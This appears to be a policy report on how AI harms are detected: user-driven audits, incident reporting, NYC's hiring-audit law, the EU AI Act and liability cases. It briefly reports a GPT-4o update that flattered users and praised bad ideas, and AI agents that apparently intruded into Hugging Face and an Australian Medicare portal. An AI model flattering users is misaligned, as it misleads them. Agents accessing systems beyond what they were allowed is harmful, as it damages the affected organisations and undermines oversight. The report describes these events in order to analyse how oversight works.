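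The strength of the evidence doesn't explain which cases get attention either. Guests on Booking.com who gave a hotel the lowest mark for everything found that the site turned this into a score of 2.5 out of 10. Anyone could confirm this, but guests could tell each other only through their hotel reviews, and the case got little publicity. Booking.com eventually lowered the minimum to 1. Small businesses suspected the review site Yelp of hiding good reviews of firms that didn't advertise. They had a discussion forum, and their livelihoods were at stake. Their campaign led to nearly 700 lawsuits and a lot of publicity, though the lawsuits failed and nobody proved the bias.

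Shen and colleagues found their 15 cases partly by searching the news and social media, which mostly cover complaints that drew wide attention. The cases show that users can find serious faults, but they can't be used to estimate what share of faults users find.

### Who does the work

How much work does each participant do? Li, Kingsley and colleagues (2023), in *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits*, collected 17,984 Twitter posts about four cases. Besides the cropping software, they studied:

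- ImageNet Roulette, an art project that let people see the often offensive labels an image classifier gave to their photos.
- Portrait AI, an app that redrew photos as old paintings and often made people of colour look white.
- Apple Card, a credit card that some couples accused of giving men higher limits than women.

The researchers sorted 1,800 posts by hand according to what each contributed, then trained a program to sort the rest. The table combines two of their categories, emotional reactions and posts that spread the news.

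| Case | People who posted | Posted more than once | Posts with evidence | Posts that reacted or spread the news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter cropping | 10,160 | 6% | 10% | 74% |
| ImageNet Roulette | 2,286 | 14% | 52% | 44% |
| Portrait AI | 1,226 | 10% | 73% | 26% |
| Apple Card | 1,687 | 13% | 4% | 85% |

Most people posted once and left. In each case, at most 6% of posts proposed an explanation. This is roughly what we would expect from the volunteer's dilemma, with a few people doing the testing for everyone. But the thousands who only expressed outrage also helped, because they made the fault hard for the provider to ignore.

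Portrait AI had the highest share of posts with evidence (73%) but the weakest response. Many of those posts came from people who were just sharing their portraits, so the figure overstates how much users deliberately tested the app. The developer apologized in the app's description and promised to fix the problem, but had not done so when Li and colleagues wrote. No celebrity took up the case, and few journalists covered it. The other three cases had celebrity involvement and more press coverage, or were at least started by prominent people, and each led to some action by a company, a regulator or the owners of the data. Users who want a fault fixed seem to need public attention at least as much as evidence.

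### What happens when researchers organise the users

A better tool might help users produce more evidence. In *WeAudit*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a website where people test an image generator by comparing its pictures for two prompts side by side. The site offers examples from earlier expert audits and shows which topics other users have covered. A user who finds something harmful fills in a form to describe what she saw, why it could be harmful and to whom, and how the pictures should look instead. Other people can then discuss or verify her report.

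Forty-five students at an American university used the site to test Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, for 40 minutes. They produced 164 reports, 74% of which compared two or more prompts. One student thought the pictures of "Pakistani people" looked fine before seeing that their quality was much worse than that of the pictures of "Indian people". So with the right tool, ordinary users can find some faults that a single output wouldn't reveal.

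However, the students focused mostly on race and gender, even though the site pointed out neglected topics. Of the tags they used to name the group a fault affected, 37% were for race and 32% for gender. They tried about five sets of prompts for each report, so the number of reports understates how much work they did.

After the session, the students could choose to keep using the discussion forum for three weeks. Seventeen of the 45 did so, writing 62 comments in all. Most did not, even though they had just received training. Deng and colleagues call motivating "diverse and sustained participation" a central challenge and want companies to pay people for this work. They warn that a student sample may not represent other users.

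Ten people who evaluate generative AI at technology companies reviewed the reports and said in interviews that they found them useful. But none of them had to act on the reports, and they might not have been willing to delay a product because of one.

### When a model changes overnight

Chatbot users can notice a sudden change in the model's behaviour without organising an audit. OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model, on Friday 25 April 2025. Over the weekend, users posted examples of the model flattering them and praising plainly bad ideas. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday and on Monday began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

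The company's later account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how OpenAI missed the fault. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery, and the users who tried the update in a trial seemed to like it. The update had also given more weight to users' private thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Those ratings helped to cause the problem that users later helped to expose by complaining publicly. OpenAI promised to test for flattery and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release.

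Four months later, Anthropic took much longer to find out why Claude was giving worse answers. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the first of three bugs appeared on 5 August and sent 0.8% of requests for one model to the wrong servers. A routine change on 29 August increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. Anthropic fixed the bug on 4 September, 30 days after it appeared, and dealt with the other two between 2 and 12 September.

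Users had complained during August, but Anthropic couldn't at first tell their complaints from the usual ones. Its tests didn't show the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake, and the company's privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. Anthropic promised more sensitive tests that would run continuously on the systems its customers use, and better tools for investigating complaints.

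In both cases the provider's tests had missed something that users could see. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people reported 38.3% of incidents before automatic monitors did or without any alert from them. These people presumably include the companies' own staff as well as customers.

### What users and affected people miss

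Both of these faults were easy to see or affected a lot of people. Suppose a chatbot gives 10 million answers a day and one in 100,000 is offensive, so 100 users a day see one. If 1% of them report it, the provider gets one report a day. Now suppose the faulty answers instead give a wrong drug dose, and only one in 50 of the users who get one notices. At the same reporting rate, the provider gets one report every 50 days, mixed in with complaints about everything else.

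Shen and colleagues distinguish faults that a single case can prove from faults that only a comparison can prove. When Google Photos labelled a Black programmer's friends as "gorillas", that one case was enough to show the fault. But after the researcher Latanya Sweeney saw an advertisement about arrest records next to her own name on Google, she had to search for many names to show that such advertisements appeared more often with names associated with Black people.

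A rejected job applicant is in Sweeney's position but can't run more searches. She sees only one decision, and showing that a hiring program passes 30% of men but only 20% of women would take the results of hundreds of applicants. She may not even know that a program made the decision, a problem that Stein and Dunlop (2024) raised about AI in general in *Safe beyond sale*.

In the Apple Card case, one customer's complaint was enough to start an investigation but not to establish whether the card discriminated. David Heinemeier Hansson, a well-known programmer, complained that his credit limit was 20 times his wife's although they filed joint tax returns. New York's financial regulator announced an investigation within days, but about a year and a half later it reported no unlawful discrimination against women. Critics disputed the regulator's methods. Few affected people have such a close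 match to compare themselves with.

Testing can also be risky or impossible. Li and colleagues point out that someone who wants to test a credit card issuer's decisions has to apply for the card, which may affect her credit rating. When a child welfare agency uses a prediction program to score families, the families usually can't try the program.

Organisations affected by an AI agent don't always notice either. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, disclosed an intrusion on 16 July 2026, and OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. The Australian government, by contrast, learned from OpenAI about access to a portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Two incidents are too few to show how often the affected party notices first, but if a national government can miss such access, a small company could easily miss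 it too. Noticing an intrusion also doesn't always identify its source, as Hugging Face's discovery didn't establish whose agents were responsible.

### Police patrols and fire alarms

The political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz described two ways of supervising government agencies in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984). In a "police patrol", the US Congress examines a sample of an agency's work on its own initiative, looking for violations. With "fire alarms", Congress sets up rules and procedures that let citizens and interest groups complain when an agency harms them, and it steps in when they do. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress sensibly prefers fire alarms because it wastes less time on agencies that are behaving well and other people do much of the monitoring.

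AI regulators have similar reasons to rely on complaints, since no regulator could inspect every chatbot and hiring program. But complaints reveal problems only if people can notice them. The interest groups that McCubbins and Schwartz had in mind have staff who follow an agency's decisions. Most chatbot users and job applicants, like small depositors at banks, have no such group.

Someone who notices a fault also needs a way to report it, an organisation with a duty to answer, and protection from retaliation or legal action. A way to report is the easiest of these to provide. Most chatbots have a button for rating an answer, and some laws, such as New York City's law on hiring programs and the EU's AI Act, give people different rights to complain.

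A duty to answer is much rarer, and companies have reasons not to take one on. Deng, Shen and colleagues interviewed 12 people at nine technology companies that had asked users to help find harmful behaviour (*Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice*, 2023). Their teams had trouble recruiting the right users and met internal resistance over bad publicity, profit, privacy and legal risk. A survey of 130 AI practitioners by Kallina, Bohné and Singh found that companies consult outsiders mainly for commercial reasons, such as making a product more valuable to customers (*Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, 2025). A job applicant rejected by a hiring program isn't its customer, so companies give her complaint less weight.

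Companies that want to respond to users' reports must decide which ones to believe. If they go by majority vote, they can overlook faults that only a minority recognises. In the WeAudit study, 84 paid reviewers judged the students' reports, and in a few cases most reviewers couldn't see a harm that was clear to every member of the research team. Several practitioners in that study preferred to prioritise reports that surprised other users, and one explained that these were likely to attract attention on Twitter. Prioritising such reports is a sensible way to avoid a scandal, but it favours the visible faults that users are already good at exposing.

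### Incident databases

Anyone can report a harm to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which an AI system allegedly caused harm or nearly did. The database ranks its most active contributors to encourage more reports. But providers don't have to reply to entries, and the database has no authority to order fixes. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025* counted 233 incidents in it for 2024, which is 56% more than the year before but still few for products with hundreds of millions of users. Entries come mainly from news stories, so the increase may partly reflect more news coverage of AI.

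Sidhu and colleagues found that the databases and laws they reviewed define "incident" differently. The AI Incident Database includes near misses, whereas the EU's AI Act covers only serious harm that has occurred. Aviation and other dangerous industries collect near misses systematically because these reveal hazards before anyone gets hurt, but no widely adopted system does this for AI.

In 2024, Stein and Dunlop wrote that all reporting of AI incidents was voluntary, but laws now set deadlines for some of it. The EU's AI Act gives companies between two and 15 days to report a serious incident, depending on the harm. California gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Authorities can act on these reports, but the laws mostly require companies to report what they already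 know, and a company may never learn about a harm that its users don't recognise.

### Bounties and flaw disclosure

A bounty offers money for reports of faults, as software companies have long done for security holes. In 2021 Twitter ran one for bias in its image-cropping software and released the code so that outsiders could test it. The winner, Bogdan Kulynych, altered artificial faces step by step and showed that the software favored those that looked younger, slimmer and lighter-skinned. Ordinary users miss this kind of fault because finding it takes many comparisons. However, the competition attracted people with technical skills, and Twitter held it after users had already forced it to address the bias.

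Companies that run bug bounties and other vulnerability programmes usually give people a way to report faults, and many promise not to sue those who follow the rules. But each company decides which faults count. Companies usually accept reports of security holes but may not accept reports that a chatbot regularly gives bad medical advice.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Shayne Longpre, Kevin Klyman and others, proposes a way to fill this gap. Outsiders would report flaws of any type on a standard form, and providers would run disclosure programmes with legal protection for people who test in good faith. A coordination centre would pass each report to all the companies it might concern, because the same flaw often affects several models. This proposal comes closest to a complete fire alarm, but it would help researchers and skilled users most, since a person who doesn't realise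 that an answer is wrong won't report it.

### What drug side effects suggest

Medicine has had reporting systems for decades, with standard forms, trained doctors and legal duties for manufacturers, yet most side effects still go unreported. Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir's *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (2006) reviewed 37 studies that compared the number of reported reactions with the number researchers found or estimated by other means. In the median study, 94% of reactions went unreported. The median was still 85% in the 19 studies of specific serious reactions to particular drugs.

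People who use AI systems have less help than patients do, and nobody examines them afterwards, so they probably report an even smaller share of the harm they suffer. How much this matters depends on the fault. With drug reactions, regulators need many reports to see a pattern, because a doctor can't repeat a patient's reaction to prove that the drug caused it. But if a chatbot user finds a prompt that reliably produces a dangerous answer, a single report may be enough, because anyone can try the prompt. Other AI faults are harder to check, since nobody outside the hospital can rerun a case of sepsis that the AI missed, and a rejected applicant can't rerun her application. If only 6% of such cases are reported, the people collecting the reports could take years to notice a problem.

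## What happens when the law orders deployers to check

Because complaints miss so much harm, some lawmakers have ordered deployers to check their systems even when no one has complained. In July 2023, New York City became the first jurisdiction to require bias audits of commercial AI systems, according to *Null Compliance* (2024), a study by researchers at Cornell University and the research institute Data & Society.

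### What New York City requires

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) applies to employers and employment agencies that use a program to screen job candidates or employees seeking promotion. They must have an independent auditor test the program for bias before they use it and again every year. They must also post a summary of the results on their website and tell candidates who live in the city about the program at least ten business days before using it. The law has no exemption for small employers.

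The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unaudited use counts as a separate violation, so a year of it could cost an employer between about $182,000 and $547,000.

The auditor calculates the program's selection rate for each sex, each race or ethnicity, and each combination of the two. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. In an example from the city's rules, a program selects 215 of 412 white men (52.2%) and 95 of 226 Black men (42.0%), so the impact ratio for Black men is 0.806. The ratio for Native American women is 0.789, but only 17 of them applied. If the program had selected eight of them instead of seven, their ratio would have been 0.90. The auditor may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, as these women do.

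US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer whose audit shows a ratio of 0.5 has met its audit duty once it publishes the figure, though other discrimination laws still apply. National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* notes that, under the city's guidance, employers don't have to act on the results.

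The law requires employers to have the program audited, but it doesn't set a safety condition to judge the result against or require employers to act on it. The audit also doesn't measure accuracy, so a program that picked candidates at random would do very well.

### What 155 students found

In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell students looked for audits and notices the way a job seeker might. After an hour's training, they spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its pages on LinkedIn and Indeed. The sample came mostly from employers that had hired Cornell graduates, so it is weak evidence about shops or restaurants.

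| Employers | Number | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With openings in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without openings there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had posted both documents. The researchers decline to conclude that about 95% of the employers were breaking the law. An employer with no audit on its website may not use a hiring program, may never have heard of the law, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may also have posted the audit where the students couldn't find it, or had one done and kept it private. Missing notices are even weaker evidence of a violation, since an employer can email them after somebody applies.

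An employer may also have decided that the law doesn't apply to its program. The city's rules cover a program only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. If two employers use identical software, the law may apply to only one of them, depending on how much their recruiters rely on it, which outsiders can't see. When the researchers had Consumer Reports email the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law didn't apply to them.

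*Null Compliance* takes its title from this situation, in which nobody can tell a violation from an exemption. Nobody knows how many of the 267 employers used a program that the law covers. If only 14 did, they may all have complied, but if a quarter did, about one in five complied. The researchers cite surveys that show wide use of AI in hiring, which makes a figure as low as 14 hard to believe, but those surveys don't separate programs that the law covers from those it doesn't.

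### Why an employer might hide its audit

The published audits look suspiciously good. Only nine of their 386 impact ratios are below 0.8, yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many hiring programs on the market, perhaps most, have ratios below that. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit of a covered program and then didn't publish it. Before the students began their search, one employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8.

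The researchers can't prove that employers hide bad results, but they explain why an employer might. A federal agency or a rejected applicant could use a ratio below 0.8 as evidence in a discrimination case, which could cost the employer more than the city's fines.

Suppose an audit costs $20,000, and an employer that skips it and gets caught is fined $182,000. Considering only the fine, the audit is cheaper than skipping it if the chance of getting caught is above 11%. If the employer expects a bad result, and publishing it would add $100,000 to its expected legal costs, complying is cheaper only if that chance is above 66%. Employers whose programs most need attention therefore have the strongest financial reason not to comply.

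That calculation has changed since 2023. In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to cases based on a practice's unequal effects, but in December 2025 New York State wrote such claims expressly into its human rights law.

A good audit result isn't conclusive either. A Stanford study found that hiring tools can pass bias audits while still discriminating by race and role, as reported in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026). This could happen when an audit combines results for different jobs. In a hypothetical example, a program selects half of the 900 men and half of the 900 women who apply for office jobs. For warehouse jobs, it selects 50 of 100 men but only 20 of 100 women. Women's impact ratio, which is their selection rate divided by men's, is 0.94 overall but 0.4 for warehouse jobs.

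The law was also supposed to help job seekers choose where to apply. The students clicked through an average of 17 pages looking for a notice and 19 looking for an audit, and often found neither. None of the published reports explained enough to help an applicant choose. Even with a clear report, applicants would still have to guess where to apply, because employers don't have to publish how biased their human recruiters are, and most don't have to offer a human review in place of the automated one.

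### How the city enforced the law

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported that the department's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025 had been ineffective. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while state auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems.

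The 17 potential violations may involve fewer than 17 companies, since one company can have several. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that they concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and public posting. All 32 companies were already known to have published an audit, so the review could find badly done audits but not employers that had published none.

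The department relied mostly on complaints to find other violations but received very few, according to the Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). When state auditors called the city's 311 hotline to test it, 75% of the calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer.

Better call handling would solve only part of this problem. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* invites people to report an employer that used a hiring program without an audit, a published summary or the required notices. But applicants have to know that the employer used a program before they can report it, and they are least likely to know when the employer didn't give the required notices.

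The department was also not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law, its commissioner at the time told the City Council in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (Mayuga, 2025). The city's technology office had agreed to help, but the Comptroller found that the department rarely asked for help.

The department told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread violations, but this is weak reassurance because it rarely looked for them. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to route complaints properly, examine audits more closely and ask employers to demonstrate their programs. But it declined to study why so few people complain, to set up ways of finding violations without relying on complaints, or to investigate fully the potential violations that the state had found.

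Sources disagree on whether the department can look for violations on its own initiative. *Null Compliance* describes the law as giving it no such power, whereas Timko and Schmidt report that the law allows proactive enforcement but that the department rarely used it. The department can at least read employers' websites, as it did for the 32 companies.

The city has since toughened its enforcement in general. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026) describes the first ten months of a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The mayor plans to add 71 positions to the department's staff of 450, and the department has a new division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists. In September 2026 it reached a $131.5 million settlement with the delivery company DoorDash over workers' pay. DoorDash must also set up a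 system that lets workers send information about their trips directly to the department.

A similar system for job applicants would help the department see which employers use hiring programs. Nobody seems to have reported a fine under Local Law 144 in the more than three years since enforcement began. The department has issued a policy statement warning companies about harmful uses of algorithms and proposed a rule that would stop them from blaming their software for violations of consumer law. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how hiring programs and other algorithmic tools affect employees.

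### What the EU's AI Act will require

The EU's AI Act requires much more of deployers than a yearly audit, but there is no record yet of how well they comply. Its main duties for deployers apply to "high-risk" systems, and a July 2026 amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. A person who uses a chatbot for private purposes isn't a deployer under the Act and has no duty to check anything. A travel agency's customer-service chatbot normally isn't high-risk, so the main duties wouldn't apply to the agency's use of it.

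Suppose an employer in Spain uses a high-risk program to rank job applicants. Article 26 requires it to do the following:

- Use the program according to the provider's instructions.
- Put a person with the necessary competence, training and authority in charge of overseeing it.
- Make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and representative enough for the program's purpose.
- Monitor how the program works, using the instructions as a guide, and pass relevant information to the provider.
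- Keep the logs that the program generates, as far as it controls them, for at least six months.
- Tell its workers and their representatives before it uses such a program on them, and tell applicants that a high-risk system is involved in decisions about them.
- Stop using the program and inform the provider and the authorities if it has reason to think that the program, used as instructed, endangers health, safety or fundamental rights.

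If the employer identifies a serious incident, it must tell the provider immediately, and then the authorities. The duties cover all four steps of a check, some more fully than others.

| Step | What the Act supplies | What the employer still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Know the condition | Instructions that state the program's purpose, limits and tested accuracy | Whether its own applicants and jobs fit the instructions |
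| Observe the system | Logs, a trained overseer and a duty to monitor | What to measure, how many cases to read and how often |
| Judge the result | Very little | How large a shortfall is a problem |
| Act on the answer | A duty to inform others and suspend use | When its suspicion is strong enough |

Judging the results is the weakest step. If the instructions for a hiring program give an accuracy of 85% and the employer measures 81% on 300 applicants, chance alone could explain the difference. Article 26 doesn't specify whether the employer should keep testing, call the provider or switch the program off. Employers often can't measure a hiring program's accuracy at all.

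The employer's duty to suspend use depends on what it knows, and an employer that never looks at its logs has no reason to suspect a risk. The duty to monitor is meant to prevent this, but an employer could claim to have met it by glancing at a dashboard once a month. Keeping only six months of logs also limits what a later investigation can find. If the program scores 20 applicants a day, the logs cover about 3,600 of them, which is enough to reveal a common fault but not a very rare one.

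Article 27 also requires some deployers to assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before they first use most kinds of high-risk system. It covers public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI to score credit or to price life and health insurance. They have to describe who could be affected, what harm could follow, how people will oversee the system and what will happen if something goes wrong, and then send the results to the authorities. The assessment should help a public agency learn the conditions before it starts. The agency also can't write one without knowing that it is using the system, and many US federal agencies couldn't show that they knew this about their own systems. But the assessment is a forecast of harm, and the agency doesn't have to test the system on its own cases.

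Providers also have monitoring duties. Under Article 72 they must collect and analyse data on how a high-risk system performs throughout its life, including data from deployers, and Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents to the authorities. This monitoring could be more useful than any single employer's check, because a provider with 400 customers can see a pattern that none of them could find alone. But it works only if customers send their data, and Article 26 leaves them to judge which information is relevant.

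The Act gives affected people two rights. Article 85 lets anyone who has reason to think somebody has broken the Act complain to a national authority, which has to take complaints into account but doesn't have to investigate each one. Article 86 lets people ask the deployer to explain a decision that significantly affects them, including the AI system's role in it. A rejected applicant can learn from this how the system influenced the decision, but not whether it treats women worse than men. Under Article 89, only companies that build a general-purpose model into their own AI systems can complain about the model's provider, so an employer that merely uses the finished product can't.

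A deployer that breaches Article 26 risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two, so a company with a turnover of €2 million would pay at most €60,000.

The European Commission estimated in the impact assessment for its 2021 proposal that human oversight would cost the deployer of a high-risk system about €5,000 to €8,000 a year in staff time. The final Act added duties that the estimate didn't cover, such as the fundamental rights assessment. Even the original figure is at least ten times what a test was worth to the small company in the earlier example, so few small companies would spend it voluntarily, though it would be a minor expense for a hospital group.

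### US states are ordering notices instead of checks

In 2024 Colorado passed the most demanding state law on deployers, then repealed it before it took effect. As National Law Review's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026) explains, the law would have required employers to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination by high-risk AI systems, and to assess the systems' risks. The legislature delayed its start from February to June 2026. Elon Musk's company xAI sued in April, the US Department of Justice joined the case on xAI's side, and the court suspended enforcement. In May the governor signed a narrower replacement.

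Sheppard's *The Machine Learning Curve* (2026) lists the new law's requirements for employers. They must tell people before using an automated system that materially influences an important decision about them. If the decision goes against someone, the employer has 30 days to explain the decision and the system's role in plain language. The person can then correct the data about them and ask for a human to reconsider. The law no longer requires employers to assess the system's risks.

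As of mid-November 2026, the law was due to take effect on 1 January 2027, but the state's attorney general had not finished the detailed rules. The court's suspension also covers the new law and will last until the court decides xAI's request to block it. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and an employer gets 60 days to fix a violation that he considers fixable.

The right to human reconsideration could still produce some checks. If a program rejects 1,000 applicants and 2% of them ask for a review, a person has to look at 20 of its decisions. If 12 of those were bad, the employer would know that something is wrong. But it could learn little about the other 980 from one or two bad decisions, because people who ask for a review may be more likely than others to have a good case.

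Connecticut borrowed parts of New York City's approach but left out the audit. From October 2027, employers there must tell applicants and employees which decision program they use, for what purpose and with which kinds of personal data. The notice must include the program's trade name, which could help people link complaints about the same product at different employers. Connecticut doesn't require employers to test for bias, but it gives them a reason to, because they can point to the testing if they face a discrimination complaint.

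Since January 2026, it has been illegal in Illinois to use AI in employment decisions in a way that has a discriminatory effect, and employers must tell employees when they use AI for such decisions. The state hasn't settled how employers must give this notice, since it postponed its detailed rules in June. Illinois lets employers work out how to avoid discrimination, whereas New York City requires a measurement but doesn't forbid any result. The Illinois approach gives a large employer a reason to test its program, because a finding of discrimination would be expensive. It has less effect on a small employer that has never heard of the law or couldn't interpret a test.

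California has gone furthest in requiring human involvement. From July 2027, its No Robo Bosses Act requires a person to take part in decisions to discipline or dismiss employees, according to National Law Review's *US Employers Face Evolving State Obligations for Human Resources AI / ADMT Use*. That person could notice a bad recommendation, but a busy manager can approve one without reading it.

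### Paperwork or capacity

New York City offers plenty of evidence for doubting that such duties produce anything besides documents. An employer there can comply by letting its supplier arrange the audit and posting the result where hardly anyone will find it. The city's rules allow several employers to rely on one audit, as long as each employer that has past data contributes it. The 18 reports in the Cornell study included only 13 different ones, because some employers had posted their supplier's report.

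Sharing an audit saves money, but an employer that posts somebody else's report learns little about how the program treats its own applicants, and its staff don't get better at testing software.

*Null Compliance* still defends the law, arguing that it is most likely to work by making employers stop, measure results and discuss whether they need the program at all. The paper has a little evidence for this from one employer, which said it used hiring programs elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City. But dropping a program isn't the same as checking it, and the recruiters who replace it may be more biased.

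A better argument for duties is that they can make later checks cheaper. The small company in the earlier example wouldn't run a $3,000 test that was worth $500 to it. Suppose $2,700 of that pays for collecting logs and training someone to read them. If the law already makes the company pay for both, the test costs only another $300, and the company should run it. This argument works for duties that leave logs and trained people with the deployer, as Article 26 would, but hardly for an audit that the supplier arranges or a notice that a lawyer drafts once.

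There is little evidence that legal duties build the capacity to test AI systems. In American hospitals, supplier tools and central teams seem to have done more than new laws to spread thorough testing. So a duty will probably help most in organisations that already have such tools and teams, since they may only need a reason to schedule a test.

Article 26 will probably lead small deployers to keep logs, because the software creates them automatically, and to name a responsible person, because that takes an afternoon. That person is more likely to read the logs if someone regularly asks what she found. Most deployers will be able to produce a monitoring policy if authorities ask for one, but a company that never monitored its system will have much more trouble providing its last three results and explaining what it did about them.

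## How liability, contracts and insurance change the incentive

Legal duties can make a test cheaper for a deployer. Liability makes the test more valuable, because the deployer must then pay for harm that others would otherwise bear.

In the earlier example, a faulty hiring program would cost a small company $20,000 and its rejected applicants $180,000. The chance of a fault is 5%, and a $3,000 test would prevent half of the loss. If the company has to compensate the applicants for a share x of their losses, the test is worth this much to it:

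5% × 50% × ($20,000 + x × $180,000) = $500 + x × $4,500.

That is more than $3,000 once x is above 56%. Applicants probably recover much less than this, since many don't know they have a claim. If they recover only a tenth of their losses, the test is worth $950. Legal fees can matter more than compensation. If a fault always led to a lawsuit that cost $100,000 to defend, the test would be worth another $2,500, and the company should run it.

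If testing protects the company from claims, it can be worthwhile even when the company bears a smaller share of the losses. US courts judge negligence by what is reasonable, which can require more care than is common. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) give the example of a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio. Tugboats commonly went without one, but the court still found a breach of duty because a radio cost so little compared with the lost cargo.

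By the same reasoning, a $3,000 test that prevents an expected $5,000 of harm is reasonable care. Suppose a company owes the applicants nothing if it runs the test, but pays a share x of their losses if it skips it. Skipping the test costs the company $1,000 in its own expected losses plus x × $9,000. Testing costs $3,000 plus the $500 of its own expected losses that the test doesn't prevent. Testing is therefore cheaper when x is above 28%, half the earlier figure. Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary standards, such as NIST's framework for managing AI risks, can carry legal weight in this way.

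### Whom the courts have held responsible

The simplest case began in 2022, when Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about the airline's discount for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot told him he could apply after buying his ticket, which contradicted the airline's policy, and Air Canada refused to pay. It later argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) reports that a Canadian tribunal rejected that defence and awarded Moffatt C$812.02. The tribunal also saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the airline's website against another.

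The decision makes the deployer bear the loss, but the loss is small. With the same 5% and 50% as before, a C$3,000 test would pay for itself only if a fault led to about 150 awards of this size, and few people sue over a few hundred dollars. The bad publicity probably gave Air Canada a stronger reason to test its chatbot than the award did.

In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for the AI summaries in its search results. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that the court rejected the defence that users can check the answers themselves. So neither Google nor Air Canada could escape liability by leaving the checking to users.

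The most important American case, *Mobley v. Workday*, could shift losses from deployers to providers. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's screening software, and all of them rejected him. In 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers. Chang explains in *Algorithm as Agent* (2026) that US discrimination law covers an employer's "agents" as well as the employer. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case continue on the theory that Workday was such an agent, because its software allegedly recommended some candidates and rejected others instead of just applying the employers' criteria.

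In May 2025 Judge Lin gave preliminary approval for older applicants across the country to sue Workday together for age discrimination. Workday had disclosed that its software processed about 1.1 billion applications during the period covered by the case. Liability of even one cent per application would total $11 million, so Workday has a much stronger reason to test the software than any one of its small customers.

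In June 2026 Lin also allowed claims under California law, including those from people who live and applied for jobs outside the state. According to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, she held that an employer's agent can be directly liable in California for its own discriminatory conduct. She hasn't yet decided whether Workday's software discriminates.

Employers would be unwise to stop checking hiring software just because its vendor is the defendant. The same laws apply to their own hiring decisions. SGR's *AI Hiring Tools Under Fire* reports that the court has ordered Workday to hand over its customer list, which could lead to claims against the employers on it. Chang's argument that Workday is an agent also relies on employers keeping powers such as auditing the software's results and overruling it, even if they never use them. Software that only filters applicants by an employer's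 own rules probably wouldn't count as an agent under Chang's argument, so the employer would bear the loss.

### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and makes the manufacturer pay for harm caused by a defect even if the manufacturer wasn't negligent.

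Only individuals can claim compensation under the directive, for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to personal property or data. A patient who suffers such harm because a sepsis program failed to flag her could have a claim if the program was defective. The directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, so Moffatt couldn't have used it. Discrimination alone isn't enough for a claim either, so the directive wouldn't help a rejected job applicant.

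The patient could sue the program's manufacturer or the maker of a defective component, such as the model inside it. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, she could sue the importer or the manufacturer's EU representative. The list of liable parties doesn't include a hospital that only uses the program. But a company or hospital that substantially modifies a product and then puts it into service counts as a manufacturer. Courts will have to decide whether fine-tuning a model is a substantial modification, which matters to large hospital groups such as those that run their own versions of Epic's model.

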